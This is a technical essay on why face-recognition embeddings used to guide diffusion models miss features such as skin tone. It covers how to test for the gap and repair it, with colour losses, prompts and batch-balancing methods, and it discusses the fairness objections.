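A mole covers only a few pixels of a 112 × 112 crop, so any change that small might barely move the embedding. A useful control is to alter an equally small area that should matter for identity, such as the corner of an eye. Editing software can also change a picture in unintended ways, so a second control is to pass the photograph through the same software without changing the feature. This shows how much of the embedding distance comes from the software.

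*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) varies one attribute at a time in generated faces and compares the resulting shifts in the embedding with the distances between photographs of the same person. All the networks it tested were least sensitive to low-level attributes such as contrast and illumination, and more sensitive to age and head angle. AdaFace responded slightly more than ArcFace to hair colour and hue, although the two networks have similar designs.

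The comparison distances must come from images cropped and aligned in the same way as the edited pairs. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) set similarity thresholds that only a small, fixed share of different-person pairs would exceed. For one network, MobileFace, the threshold was 0.288 with aligned crops and 0.402 with whole images, because whole images of different people share backgrounds and framing. Image quality also affects similarity. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition test, the similarity between photographs of the same person dropped sharply when faces were small, partly hidden or in profile.

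Guidance works on the clean-image estimate x̂₀, which is blurry for much of sampling, so the tester should repeat the measurement on these estimates. At each of several noise levels, the tester adds the same noise to x and x′, computes x̂₀ for each with the diffusion model, and compares the embeddings of the two estimates.

An edit can also move the embedding without taking it further from the reference, so the tester measures the loss directly. The tester uses a second photograph of the same person as the reference and records how much the edit raises the loss. If the average rise is δ, guidance of strength λ multiplies the odds of the right skin tone by about e^{λδ}, as in the earlier example of partial insensitivity. If δ is 0.005 and the sampler produces realistic images only up to λ = 50, the factor is at most about 1.3, which is too small to help much.

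### Probes and gradients

Even if the loss barely responds to a feature, the embedding may still contain it. This can be tested with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the embedding. If the probe succeeds, a different loss on the same embedding might steer the feature, while failure suggests that the user needs another network.

The photographs used to test a probe must show different people from those used to train it. Otherwise the probe can recognise a person and recall that person's skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) measured this error with a skin-tone classifier. Its accuracy, averaged over ten tones, was 90.5 per cent when photographs of the same people appeared in training and testing, but 35.6 per cent on people it had never seen. The risk is probably greater with face-recognition embeddings, because they are made to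 identify people.

A successful probe may predict skin tone from the shape of the face rather than its colour, and the published results on Crystalface did not rule this out. One can check this by training the probe on ordinary photographs and testing it on recoloured copies. If its predictions follow the new colour, the embedding contains information about the colour itself, but if they stay with the original tone, the probe relies on other features.

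The gradient shows whether the loss would push an image in the right direction. Take a face with the wrong skin tone, and let d be the change in pixels that would correct it. With g as the gradient of the loss at this face, compute

−(g · d) / (‖g‖ · ‖d‖)

This equals 1 if following the gradient produces exactly the correction, and 0 if the two are unrelated. In a 112 × 112 colour crop, two random directions typically give about ±0.005, so a value that small is not evidence of steering.

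A feature may score low even if the network detects it, because adversarial patterns can make up most of the gradient. A second check is to take many gradient steps without the diffusion model, as Shen and colleagues did with birds, and measure whether the skin's average colour moves towards the reference.

The tester should then send the gradient through the diffusion model, once with the original reference and once with a recoloured copy. If the skin darkens by the same amount both times, the change comes from correlations in the prior, not from the reference's skin tone.

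### Comparing generated images with their references

Tests on photographs cannot predict everything that happens during sampling. The next step is to generate images from the same starting noises without guidance and at several guidance strengths, then measure the feature in these images and in the references. The results need to be separate for each group.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the average skin lightness L* for three guidance networks that reach the same identity similarity.

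| Network and reference group | References | No guidance | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dark-skinned | 40 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| A, light-skinned | 68 | 62 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| B, dark-skinned | 40 | 62 | 55 | 47 | 43 |
| B, light-skinned | 68 | 62 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| C, dark-skinned | 40 | 62 | 58 | 52 | 48 |
| C, light-skinned | 68 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 76 |

The two groups of references differ by 28 units. With network A, the generated groups differ by only 3 units under strong guidance and both stay close to the unguided average, which is the pattern of a blind spot. Network B reproduces 24 of the 28 units, and its results keep improving as guidance strength rises.

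Network C reproduces the whole difference but makes everyone 8 units too light. It responds to skin tone, so the likely fault is something that brightens all the images, such as excessive guidance strength. A tester who looked only at dark-skinned references under strong guidance would find errors of 20 units for A and 8 for C, and might mistake C's fault for a milder version of A's.

A more direct test of cause and effect is to recolour the skin in the reference images and generate again from the same noise. If the generated images don't change, the reference's skin tone has no influence on them. Because recolouring changes only the tone, the result can't be explained by guidance copying another feature that usually goes with that tone.

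The values in the unguided column depend heavily on the generator. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measured skin lightness (L*) in generated images that a classifier labelled as showing Black people. The average L* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Results from one generator therefore do not carry over to another, even with the same guidance network.

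The number of reference people limits the precision of the test. If a group has 50 people, each person contributes one image, and the tone is wrong in two thirds of the images, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Generating more images per person reduces the effect of random noise but does not make the sample of people more representative.

Synthetic faces can fill gaps among the references, but they affect the measured size of a bias. Geradts had to remove 70 per cent of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26 per cent of the Northern European faces. The direction of the bias did not depend on the generator, so a test on synthetic references can indicate which group fares worse, but estimating how much worse requires real photographs.

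### Scoring with a different network

Many evaluations score guided images with the guidance network itself, so they have the same blind spot. An image that guidance has optimised successfully will score well even if every feature in the blind spot is wrong.

A second network helps only if it detects features that the first one discards. Two face-recognition networks with similar training probably discard similar features, which is consistent with the close agreement between the two ArcFace networks in the MYSTIQUE study.

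For text guidance, Shen and colleagues guided with CLIP-B/16 and scored the results with CLIP-L/14, a larger network that divides the image into smaller patches. Scoring with a second network guards against adversarial patterns peculiar to the first, but not against blind spots that the two share.

If a prompt asks for a cat on the left and the image has it on the right, CLIP-L/14 is likely to miss the mistake too. An object detector would be better for checking the cat's position.

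Any evaluator should pass the same editing test applied to the guidance network. If swapping the cat and the dog hardly changes its score, it cannot measure their positions, however different its architecture is. For skin tone, the evaluator can measure colour directly, without an embedding.

Cheng and colleagues applied this principle to the shape of the face. They rendered faces from three-dimensional models, so they could compare each target's true shape with the shape in the results. MYSTIQUE recovered the target's shape more accurately than any competing method, although InSwapper had a higher ArcFace score.

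### Skin colour as a number

The Individual Typology Angle (ITA), which the MYSTIQUE study used, is the arctangent, in degrees, of (L* − 50)/b*. The b* value is positive for yellow and negative for blue. The usual bands are very light (above 55 degrees), light (41 to 55), intermediate (28 to 41), tan (10 to 28), brown (−30 to 10) and dark (below −30). Skin with L* = 60 and b* = 18 has an ITA of 29 degrees, which is intermediate.

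Lighting can easily change the result. For the same person, a brighter exposure that raises L* to 70 gives an ITA of 48 degrees (light), while a darker one that lowers L* to 50 gives 0 degrees (brown). Coloured light can cause larger errors. With L* at 60, a slightly yellow skin colour (b* = 3) gives 73 degrees (very light), but a slightly blue one (b* = −3) gives −73 degrees (dark).

Differences of this size occur in practice. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared photographs of the same eight people taken on the same day with three devices. Faces photographed with one device were on average 21.7 L* units darker than with another, which is more than the 20-unit error that network A makes for dark-skinned references in the invented example. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-disease diagnosis, abandoned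 an analysis by ITA because many pictures in its "dark" category were dark from shadows, hair or imaging faults.

The formula also omits a*, which runs from green to red. Skin with L* = 60 and b* = 18 has the same ITA whether a* is 10 or 20, although the second colour is clearly redder. Thong and colleagues therefore measure the hue of the skin, the angle whose tangent is b*/a*, alongside its lightness. In this example, the hue falls from 61 to 42 degrees as a* rises from 10 to 20. Cook and colleagues add that the formula's fixed reference point of L* = 50 has no theoretical basis.

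The choice of pixels also matters. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of extracting skin colour from 827 portraits. One averages the pixels in two squares on the cheeks. Another sorts the facial pixels into five colour clusters and averages the three lightest, to avoid shadows. The other two apply these methods after TRUST, a program that uses the whole scene to separate the light from the colour of the skin.

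Researchers transferred each extracted skin colour to a virtual human and compared the rendered skin with the original. The errors were consistently larger for darker skin, and the extraction methods also behaved differently across skin tones. Averaging the lightest clusters probably makes skin look lighter than it is, but much of this error cancels out if the tester uses the same method on reference and generated images.

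Averages can also hide uneven colour. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) recommends comparing the distribution of ITA over all skin pixels. This could reveal a generated face that has one bright cheek and one dark one but matches the reference on average.

### Labels from people and software

People rating skin tone can allow for lighting, which ITA can't do. The two most common scales for these ratings are the Fitzpatrick scale and the Monk scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his six-type scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, so it defines the types by how skin burns and tans. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his to represent a wider range of skin colours, and raters choose among ten colour samples.

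Cook and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own skin with readings from a calibrated colour meter. The meter readings, together with factors such as race, explained 30 per cent of the variation in Fitzpatrick ratings and 57 per cent in Monk ratings. The Monk scale is therefore the better choice for images, but it is imprecise. Showing the colour samples on a white background instead of grey shifted the ratings by 0.7 steps. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, so this uncertainty also affects software that picks the nearest colour sample.

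More than 1,500 people rated the photographs from the three devices and corrected for most of the difference between devices. The images that were 21.7 units darker changed the ratings only as much as a real difference of 2 to 4 units in skin lightness would have.

But perceived race had a large effect. Raters placed white people about two Monk steps lighter than Black people with the same measured skin lightness, a difference equivalent to 17.6 L* units. The photographs showed only eight people, so the exact figure may not generalise. Such a bias could hide a failure of face guidance. If guidance copies a dark-skinned person's features but makes the skin too light, raters may see the features and label the skin darker than it is.

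Showing raters only a patch of skin would remove the cue, but *Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that annotators may agree less on patches because patches give them less context. A tester could use both kinds of picture and check whether the difference between references and generated images persists.

Even trained annotators often disagree on exact skin tone labels. In the dataset that Matias and colleagues built, annotators followed a ten-page protocol and saw example photographs of each tone in different light. They chose the same Monk tone 38.8 per cent of the time, and the same or a neighbouring tone 88 per cent. A one-step difference between a reference and a generated face is therefore weak evidence of an error, but a consistent shift over many pairs can still be informative. Testers can practise labelling with the collection from *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML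 Fairness* (2023), which has 1,515 images of 19 people in varied lighting, with labels that Monk approved.

Trained software is now about as consistent as people on photographs like those it learned from. SkinToneNet, a classifier trained by Matias and colleagues, chose the right Monk tone 43 per cent of the time and came within one step 87 per cent of the time. On one outside collection, these figures fell to 26 and 71 per cent. The classifier did better with the whole photograph than with the skin alone, probably because the surroundings help distinguish skin tone from lighting. An older program that works from pixel colours scored 12 and 28 per cent on the team's own photographs, about the same as guessing.

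### TrueSkin

*TrueSkin* (Lu, September 2025) is a dataset for recognising a person's true skin tone under difficult lighting. It has 7,299 images in six classes: dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale. Six annotators from different ethnic backgrounds labelled the images by eye, and Lu kept only the images on which at least four agreed. Lu first tried the Monk scale and a 36-step alternative, but fewer than 30 per cent of the images reached a valid consensus.

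| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| ITA of the largest colour cluster | 24.8% |
| Five multimodal models | 40.5–48.8% |
| Classifier trained on TrueSkin | 74.2% |

Dark is the most common class, at 23.3 per cent of the images, so labelling every image "dark" would have done nearly as well as ITA. The multimodal models, which take both text and images, tended to label intermediate tones as lighter than they were. A tester who used one of them as the evaluator could mistake correct tan skin for a lightening error, or miss a real error because the model had labelled the reference too light as well.

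The trained classifier was wrong by more than one class only 2.2 per cent of the time. This probably overstates its accuracy on real photographs, because about three quarters of the images came from the generator FLUX.1-dev, including 1,563 of the 1,701 in the dark class, and the agreement rule excluded the most ambiguous cases. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of medical photographs with a slightly different scale, the classifier was right 30.6 per cent of the time and within one class 78.9 per cent.

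Lu also found that other words in a prompt affect skin tone. FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin in 24.5 per cent of the images whose prompts asked for it, but in 82.5 per cent when the prompts also mentioned things like snow or night. Mentioning braided hair tended to make the skin darker. A before-and-after test of guidance therefore needs identical prompts, including the descriptions of hair and setting.

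### A colour error outside the metric

A colour metric can also have a blind spot. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (Lee, 2026) examined small networks that restore the colours of damaged photographs. After training on artificially damaged pictures, one network with 6,825 parameters left a green cast in 52 of 70 portraits. Standard measures of whole-image quality did not reveal the cast.

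To detect the cast cheaply, Lee compared each restored picture with the original and computed the average change in green minus half the sum of the average changes in red and blue:

green shift = ΔG − (ΔR + ΔB)/2

With colour values from 0 to 1, a result above 0.015 counted as a green cast. A change towards magenta, the opposite of green, gives a negative result, so it never triggers the warning.

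Lee then added a loss that penalises excess green on the skin, which reduced the number of green portraits from 52 to 1. But when Lee used the same loss on a network trained with real pairs of photographs and expert retouches, whose output already had nearly neutral skin colours, the skin became too magenta. Its average a* was 4.48 units too high, and the total skin-colour error (CIEDE2000, which combines errors in lightness, colour strength and hue) rose from 9.68 to 11.07. The green metric could not detect this error because it does not measure shifts towards magenta.

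Averaging over the whole image caused a separate problem. When Lee penalised the average green shift, the number of green portraits rose from 52 to 57. The network could reduce the penalty by making the background more magenta while the skin stayed green.

ITA would also miss the magenta error if L* and b* stayed the same, because it does not use a*. For guided faces, a tester can avoid both problems by measuring only skin pixels and reporting the signed differences in L*, a* and b* for each group, along with the total colour difference. The signed differences show whether the skin became lighter, redder or yellower. The total includes errors that cancel out when signed differences are averaged over many faces.

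## Adding the missing feature to the guidance

Fixing a blind spot requires information that the guidance loss lacks. This information can come from a second measurement of the reference photograph, a text prompt, a target for a whole batch of images, or an encoder that keeps more of the photograph. These sources differ in how much they reveal about one person. A prompt such as "dark skin" fits many people, and a target of equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned faces doesn't describe any individual.

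### A second loss for skin colour

The most direct repair measures the skin colour in the reference and adds the difference to the identity loss:

ℓ_total = ℓ_identity + w · ‖m(x̂₀) − m(reference)‖²

Here m is the average colour of the skin pixels, and w sets how much colour counts. A face-parsing network, which labels each pixel as skin, hair, lips or background, can select the skin pixels.

Such a loss can differ greatly between the right and the wrong tone. In the earlier example, the identity loss differed by only 0.005 between the two tones, so a 95 per cent chance of the right tone required a strength of about 870. If the colour loss differs by 0.5, a strength of about 8.7 gives the same chance, and the strength of the identity loss can stay unchanged.

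Mean colour also suits training-free guidance well. The clean-image estimate x̂₀ is an average of possible images, and its mean colour equals the average of those images' mean colours, provided that the same pixel positions are used in each image and the colours are plain red, green and blue values. A blurred face is an unfamiliar input for a recognition network, but its mean colour is still meaningful. If the face parser fails on the earliest estimates, a fixed patch in the middle of the face could stand in for the skin.

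In the Gaussian example, identity u and skin tone v had a correlation of 0.3, and the loss asked only for u = 2. Suppose the reference has a tone of −2, and a second factor, exp(−9(v + 2)²/2), asks for it. The precisions of the prior and the two factors add, and the new means solve

10.10u − 0.33v = 18

−0.33u + 10.10v = −18

The solution is u = 1.73 and v = −1.73. The mean tone has moved from 0.54 to −1.73, while the mean identity has slipped only from 1.80 to 1.73. Other weights on the tone give these results:

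| Weight on tone | Mean identity | Mean tone | Standard deviation of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.76 | −0.68 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0.31 |
| 99 | 1.72 | −1.97 | 0.10 |

Even a weight of 1 moves the tone more than halfway from its old mean towards −1.73. Raising the identity weight from 9 to 99 had moved the tone by 0.05 in the wrong direction.

The new loss copies whatever m measures, including the light in the reference photograph, so a person photographed in a dim room will come out too dark. To avoid this, the user can choose a reference with light similar to the planned picture, correct the reference's colours first, or enter a skin colour that the person has approved.

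### Colour targets that come from a dataset

*PGDiff* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses colour guidance to restore old photographs of faces with a frozen diffusion model. For a black-and-white portrait, it combines two losses. One compares the greyscale version of the clean-image estimate with the input, so the face keeps its structure and pattern of light and dark. The other compares the estimate with a copy of itself, recoloured so that the red, green and blue channels match the mean and variance of a chosen target. The method treats this copy as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the estimate moves towards the copy.

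Yang and colleagues average the colour statistics of a selected subset of CelebA-HQ to get what they call a universal colour tone. This target replaces the generator's typical colours with those of a collection of celebrity portraits. The colour loss pulls pictures of dark-skinned and light-skinned sitters towards the same channel averages, even though their grey values differ. Those averages also imply a certain overall brightness, so if the portrait is much darker, the two losses conflict and the result depends on their relative weight.

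Face-identity guidance has no greyscale picture to fix the lightness, so an average target would impose a typical lightness as well as a typical hue. Yang and colleagues also take colour statistics from individual reference images, which is better for likeness, and show that this changes the colour style of the output. Their colourisation scores measure image quality, and none compares a person's restored skin with its true colour.

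Statistics over a whole image can also have a blind spot. Suppose the face fills 40 per cent of the picture and the target for the average red value is 150 on a scale from 0 to 255. The face must average 105 if the background averages 180, but 195 if the background averages 120. Two very different skin colours can therefore meet the same target. Yu and colleagues use a face-parsing map to restrict the gradient to one region of the face, so that an edit leaves the other regions unchanged. Restricting both the measurement and the gradient to the skin would stop the sampler from meeting the target by changing the background.

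PGDiff also shows how a recognition loss can supply details that another loss lacks. Its first loss compares the estimate with a smooth restoration of the damaged photograph, which preserves the overall colours and layout. For badly damaged photographs, Yang and colleagues added an ArcFace loss that compares the estimate with a good photograph of the same person. In their examples, this recovered wrinkles and eye colour. Average identity similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.76, while image quality fell slightly on all three of their other measures.

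### Conflicts between losses

FreeDoM combines any number of conditions by using a weighted sum of their losses. Yu and colleagues warn that this assumes the conditions are independent, which often isn't true, and that conflicting conditions can produce poor images.

For a finished image, adding losses is harmless because each loss is a number. The independence assumption matters for a noisy image x_t, where exact guidance needs the average of exp(−λ₁ℓ₁) · exp(−λ₂ℓ₂) over all the clean images that x_t might become. That average equals the product of the two separate averages only if the losses are independent among those images. Adding two separately estimated gradients leaves out any difference between that average and the product.

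A conflict can remain even with exact guidance if the prior rarely combines the requested features. If the correlation between identity and tone in the Gaussian example rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the mean identity is 0.95 and the mean tone is −0.95, each less than halfway to its target. Raising both weights to 99 brings the means to 1.82 and −1.82, a combination that this prior almost never produces. A real sampler would probably return an implausible face. The same conflict could arise when a reference person has a rare combination of features, such as dark skin and naturally red hair.

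Two losses may also overlap. Adding a second face-recognition network with similar training mostly counts the same facial features twice. This has much the same effect as raising the guidance strength and does little to improve the skin.

### Expert networks for hair, age and other attributes

Shi and Fu's ExpertGen lets users plug in a recogniser, an attribute classifier, an age estimator or a face parser. Its main change is to replace the ordinary diffusion model with a latent consistency model, which is trained to predict nearly the same finished picture from every noise level. After 30 per cent of the steps, this model's clean-image estimates were about as good as the ordinary model's after 70 per cent, so the plugged-in network receives recognisable faces much earlier.

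The earliest estimates are still too blurred. ExpertGen therefore relies on a text prompt for the first steps and only then turns on the experts. It also clips every number in the gradient to a narrow range, which keeps a sudden change in an expert's output from ruining the picture. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results were:

| Task | Text prompt only | Universal Guidance | ExpertGen |
|---|---|---|---|
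| Identity similarity | 0.002 | 0.181 | 0.594 |
| Correct facial attribute | 49.0% | 62.5% | 80.8% |
| Age error | 4.9 years | 6.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Pixels matching the requested face map | 69.5% | 46.1% | 76.8% |

Universal Guidance may look worse here than it is. Its original paper reported an average similarity of 0.642 with FaceNet, so the settings or the choice of network probably account for part of the gap. The age error is smaller than that of leading age estimators on real photographs, so it mostly shows that the estimator's prediction was close to the target age. The identity result is more convincing because two recognition networks not used for guidance gave similarities of 0.473 and 0.516. But both are face recognisers, so they may share ArcFace's insensitivity to skin tone.

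With the larger generator SDXL, clipping raised attribute accuracy from 70.3 to 85.3 per cent and the image-quality score from 4.00 to 4.98. In an eight-step run, starting the experts at the first step damaged the image, and starting them after the third step made them too weak to change the attribute. A tone or hair expert would face the same limits.

ExpertGen combines experts by adding their gradients. Shi and Fu show pictures in which a person keeps their identity while their age or another attribute changes, but they don't measure how well these combinations work. They also report that guiding towards "blonde hair" with a single expert often makes the face female. The classifier learned from photographs in which blonde hair and female faces often occur together, so its gradient pushes towards both. Shi and Fu suggest keeping gender fixed with a suitable prompt or a second loss. An expert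 for "dark skin" might similarly change the nose, the lips or the lighting.

The available labels limit this repair as well. ExpertGen's attribute tests use the 40 labels of the CelebA dataset, which include four hair colours and pale skin but no label for brown or dark skin. Steering towards those tones requires another expert or a direct colour measurement.

### Correcting the feature with a prompt

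If the generator accepts text, the user can describe what the guidance network ignores, for example "a woman with dark brown skin and short grey hair". The prompt replaces the prior p(x) with p(x | prompt), and the identity loss reweights this new prior. In the earlier example, where dark-skinned faces were twice as likely to match the embedding, guidance produced them one third of the time. If the prompt raises their share in the prior from 20 to 80 per cent, their share after guidance is 89 per cent. Even if the embedding contained no information about skin tone, their share would be 80 per cent.

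This repair adds almost no overhead and covers features outside the recogniser's crop, such as long hair and the neck. ExpertGen uses it for identity guidance, with an initial prompt that includes attributes a classifier extracted from the reference.

Words are imprecise, though, and their effect depends on the generator's training data. With prompts alone, about half of the 40 CelebA attributes appeared in fewer than half of the images. The prompt "no beard" could produce a beard, and "rosy cheeks" worked 6 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent with an expert. The average skin lightness of faces classified as Black also differed widely between the three generators compared earlier, so the same description may produce different skin tones in different generators.

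The effect of a prompt also depends on the strength of text guidance. In classifier-free guidance, the sampler uses

ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

where y is the prompt and ∅ is an empty one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the bias at a given strength w into two parts. Model bias is the difference between the desired group shares and the shares at a reference strength. Guidance bias is the change in the shares between that reference strength and w.

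Guidance bias can grow with the guidance strength w. The target distribution is the prior times f(x)^w, where f is the probability that the image fits the request. Suppose a classifier for smiling gives women's faces 0.9 and men's faces 0.6. Guidance then multiplies the odds of a woman by 1.5^w, which is 1.5 at w = 1, about 7.6 at w = 5 and about 195 at w = 13. Kim and colleagues prove that each group's share stays fixed at every strength if f has the same distribution in each group. This group version of the invariance result applies to the target distribution, and they extend the proof to an actual sampling process only in a Gaussian setting.

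In one test, a classifier trained on noisy images guided a CelebA generator at strengths from 0 to 13. As the strength changed, the share of women in the generated images varied by 20.6 percentage points when the request was "smiling" and by 39.2 points when it was "blond hair". Training the classifier with a penalty for giving women and men different distributions of scores reduced the variation to 3.5 points for "smiling" and 12.4 points for "blond hair".

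Kim and colleagues tested text-to-image models with prompts for the faces of people in 33 occupations. On FLUX.2, the share of women varied by 15.9 points on average between w = 1 and w = 5. Guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96 per cent of the cases they examined for mostly male occupations, but in only 40 per cent for mostly female ones. They trace this asymmetry to the empty prompt, which produces more women than men. The guidance formula subtracts the empty prompt's prediction, so stronger guidance pushes the images towards men.

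Their method, StayFair, shifts the empty prompt's representation along the direction between "male" and "female", by an amount chosen for each prompt. On FLUX.2 this cut the variation to 8.4 points and left the match with the prompt almost unchanged. The model remained unbalanced. At the worst strength, the share of women was 36 points away from one half on average, compared with 44 before. Results were weaker for race on Stable Diffusion 3, where the variation fell from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

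A user who corrects skin tone with a prompt should therefore check the result at the guidance strength they plan to use. For a portrait, equal scores across groups would be a fault in the identity loss. If images with the right and wrong tones have the same distribution of losses, no strength will favour the right tone.

### Steering a batch towards a chosen balance

Some users want a varied set of faces rather than images of a particular person. For example, they may need 1,000 faces for a test set, with equal numbers of men and women. A classifier of gender, race or skin tone can steer the batch towards such a target.

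Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that assigning each image to a group in advance and guiding it towards that group can damage the image. They sorted generated female faces into quarters by their distance from a gender classifier's dividing line, then guided each quarter towards "male". Faces near the line changed easily, but those far from it became distorted. By the time the classifier can judge an image, some facial features have already formed.

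Distribution Guidance instead sets a target only for the batch. A small classifier estimates each image's group from the diffusion model's internal features, and the method averages these estimates over about 100 images. It then follows the gradient that brings the average closer to the target. Most of the images that change group are near the dividing line.

Parihar and colleagues also tried Universal Guidance with ordinary attribute classifiers. They measured imbalance by the fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the classifier's average output and equal shares, so lower is better. Without guidance, the FD for gender was 0.178, which corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37. Universal Guidance reduced it to 0.127 with a classifier trained on 30,000 images, but raised it to 0.193 with one trained on 2,000. For race, guidance with the better classifier made almost no difference,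 giving 0.326 compared with 0.334 without guidance. Distribution Guidance reached 0.049 for gender and 0.113 for race.

Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh (2026), in *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, need no new classifier. Their method, Score Guidance, describes each group with a text or with eight example images. In the version with example images, it converts these to noisy versions, computes the clean-image estimates at each noise level and averages them into an anchor. It assigns the closest images in the batch to each anchor until the quota is full. If an image's estimate is more than a distance r from its anchor ē, the method moves it to that distance:

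x̂₀ ← x̂₀ − (x̂₀ − ē) · (1 − r/‖x̂₀ − ē‖)

A small r gives accurate proportions but makes the images in a group more alike. The method also assumes that each group has one typical appearance, which is doubtful for a category such as "Black" or "female".

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, define the groups with sentences such as "a person with eyeglasses". They train a small adapter, once per generator, that takes the diffusion model's internal features and predicts how the image-text model SigLIP 2 would represent the finished picture. At each step the method assigns every image to a group so that the quotas hold and each image goes, as far as possible, to the group it already resembles. A second term favours unusual images, because guidance tends to produce typical ones.

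The three papers' results aren't directly comparable, but d'Audiffret and colleagues ran all three methods on the same CelebA-HQ generator, with 10,000 images each. They computed FID against a set of real images balanced across the groups.

| Method | Gender, FD / FID | Race, FD / FID | Eyeglasses, FD / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.666 / 73.9 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 / 64.7 | 0.012 / 65.4 | 0.075 / 66.8 |
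| Distribution Guidance | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.187 / 50.5 |
| Debias Anything, set for balance | 0.008 / 50.0 | 0.008 / 58.0 | 0.065 / 59.8 |
| Debias Anything, set for quality | 0.050 / 48.7 | 0.147 / 52.7 | 0.184 / 45.2 |

Both rows for Debias Anything include the diversity term. Score Guidance and Debias Anything came closest to equal shares, but Score Guidance had the worst image quality of the three. Distribution Guidance was less accurate on race and eyeglasses but produced better images. Debias Anything could roughly match either method, depending on its settings, without using labels for the attributes. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

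The figures for Score Guidance need particular caution. Tiwary and colleagues reported an FID of 34.6 for gender, not 64.7. d'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the two papers used different sets of real images. Because the set is balanced, the FID also improves somewhat when the proportions improve, even if no single picture looks better.

All three methods can make unrequested changes. In an example from d'Audiffret and colleagues, steering for gender turned every face towards the camera. The diversity term brought back other poses, but it also made one woman look older. In another of their tests, steering for eyeglasses changed the gender balance. Tiwary and colleagues explain that such side effects occur because, if guidance controls only attribute A, a related attribute B keeps the frequencies it has within each value of A in the training data. They therefore guide both attributes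 in turn, which reduced the discrepancy for gender and race together from 0.256 to 0.028.

### Why a balanced batch can contain unfaithful portraits

Suppose an embedding contains no information about skin tone, and half of the references show dark-skinned people. With the earlier prior, guidance gets the tone wrong for 80 per cent of dark-skinned references and 20 per cent of light-skinned ones. If a balancing method then makes half of the images dark-skinned regardless of the reference, the error rate becomes 50 per cent for both groups, but the average stays at 50 per cent.

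If the embedding makes the right skin tone twice as likely to match as the wrong one, a balanced prior would lower the error rate for dark-skinned references from 67 to 33 per cent, but raise it for light-skinned ones from 11 to 33 per cent. A faithful portrait needs a target specific to its reference, which the colour loss provides. Once every portrait has the right tone, the mix of tones in the batch matches that of the people depicted.

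An added classifier also has blind spots and biases. A skin-tone classifier can mistake shadow for dark skin, and a gender classifier may respond mainly to hair length. The measurements depend on the classifier too. For unguided CelebA-HQ generators of the same type, Parihar and colleagues reported a discrepancy of 0.251 for eyeglasses, and d'Audiffret and colleagues reported 0.666. By the same formula, about a third of the faces wore glasses in the first study and about 3 per cent in the second. The second group corrected for known classifier errors, which may explain much of the gap. Anyone who adds a classifier should test it with edited photographs, just as they would test the original guidance network, and score the results with something else.

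### Objections to demographic classifiers

One objection is that the categories don't fit the people. The main tests in *Balancing Act* divide everyone into black and white, and count brown-skinned people as black. d'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may impose fixed categories, including binary gender and four races. Such classifiers also rely only on appearance, which may not match how a person identifies.

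Supporters of balancing can reply that detecting an imbalance requires some way of grouping images, and that refusing to classify leaves the generator's default in place. This reply is stronger for audits than for guidance. A crude category distorts a statistic in an audit, but it can produce a stereotype in guidance, because the gradient also reshapes faces towards what the classifier scores as typical of the group.

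The same technique can also exclude people. d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a method that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. They add that other methods for controlling an attribute can do the same. Prompts can also exclude people, so withholding these methods would not remove the risk, although automatic quotas make exclusion easier to apply at scale.

There is also no general answer to which proportions are fair. Tiwary and colleagues describe equal shares as only one mathematical dimension of fairness and want people to review how the images will be used. All three methods accept other targets, but someone still has to choose and defend them.

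Balancing helps in some applications. Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 images of white people and 1,000 of Black people, then added 9,000 generated images of Black people. Accuracy rose from 75.8 to 91.0 per cent for Black women and from 70.3 to 90.7 per cent for Black men, and fell by about two points for white people. The generated images were meant to add variety, and none had to resemble a real person.

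A portrait service has less reason to use a demographic classifier, because it can measure the skin colour in the photograph or ask the customer instead of inferring race. A continuous measure of skin colour also avoids racial categories in group statistics, but it cannot detect whether a generator gives everyone similar facial features.

### Replacing the encoder

Sometimes the simplest solution is to use a guidance network that captures the missing feature. A user can take the embedding from an earlier layer, which often keeps more colour and texture, or switch to a network trained for another task.

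FreeDoM's style guidance, for example, uses a loss that is sensitive to colour and texture. It computes the Gram matrix of features from the third layer of CLIP's image encoder, which is a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the image. The loss is the squared difference between the tables for the reference and the clean-image estimate. The table doesn't record positions, so it captures colours and textures without the layout. Applied to a cropped patch of skin or hair, the loss could preserve freckles or the texture of curls, which an average colour would miss.

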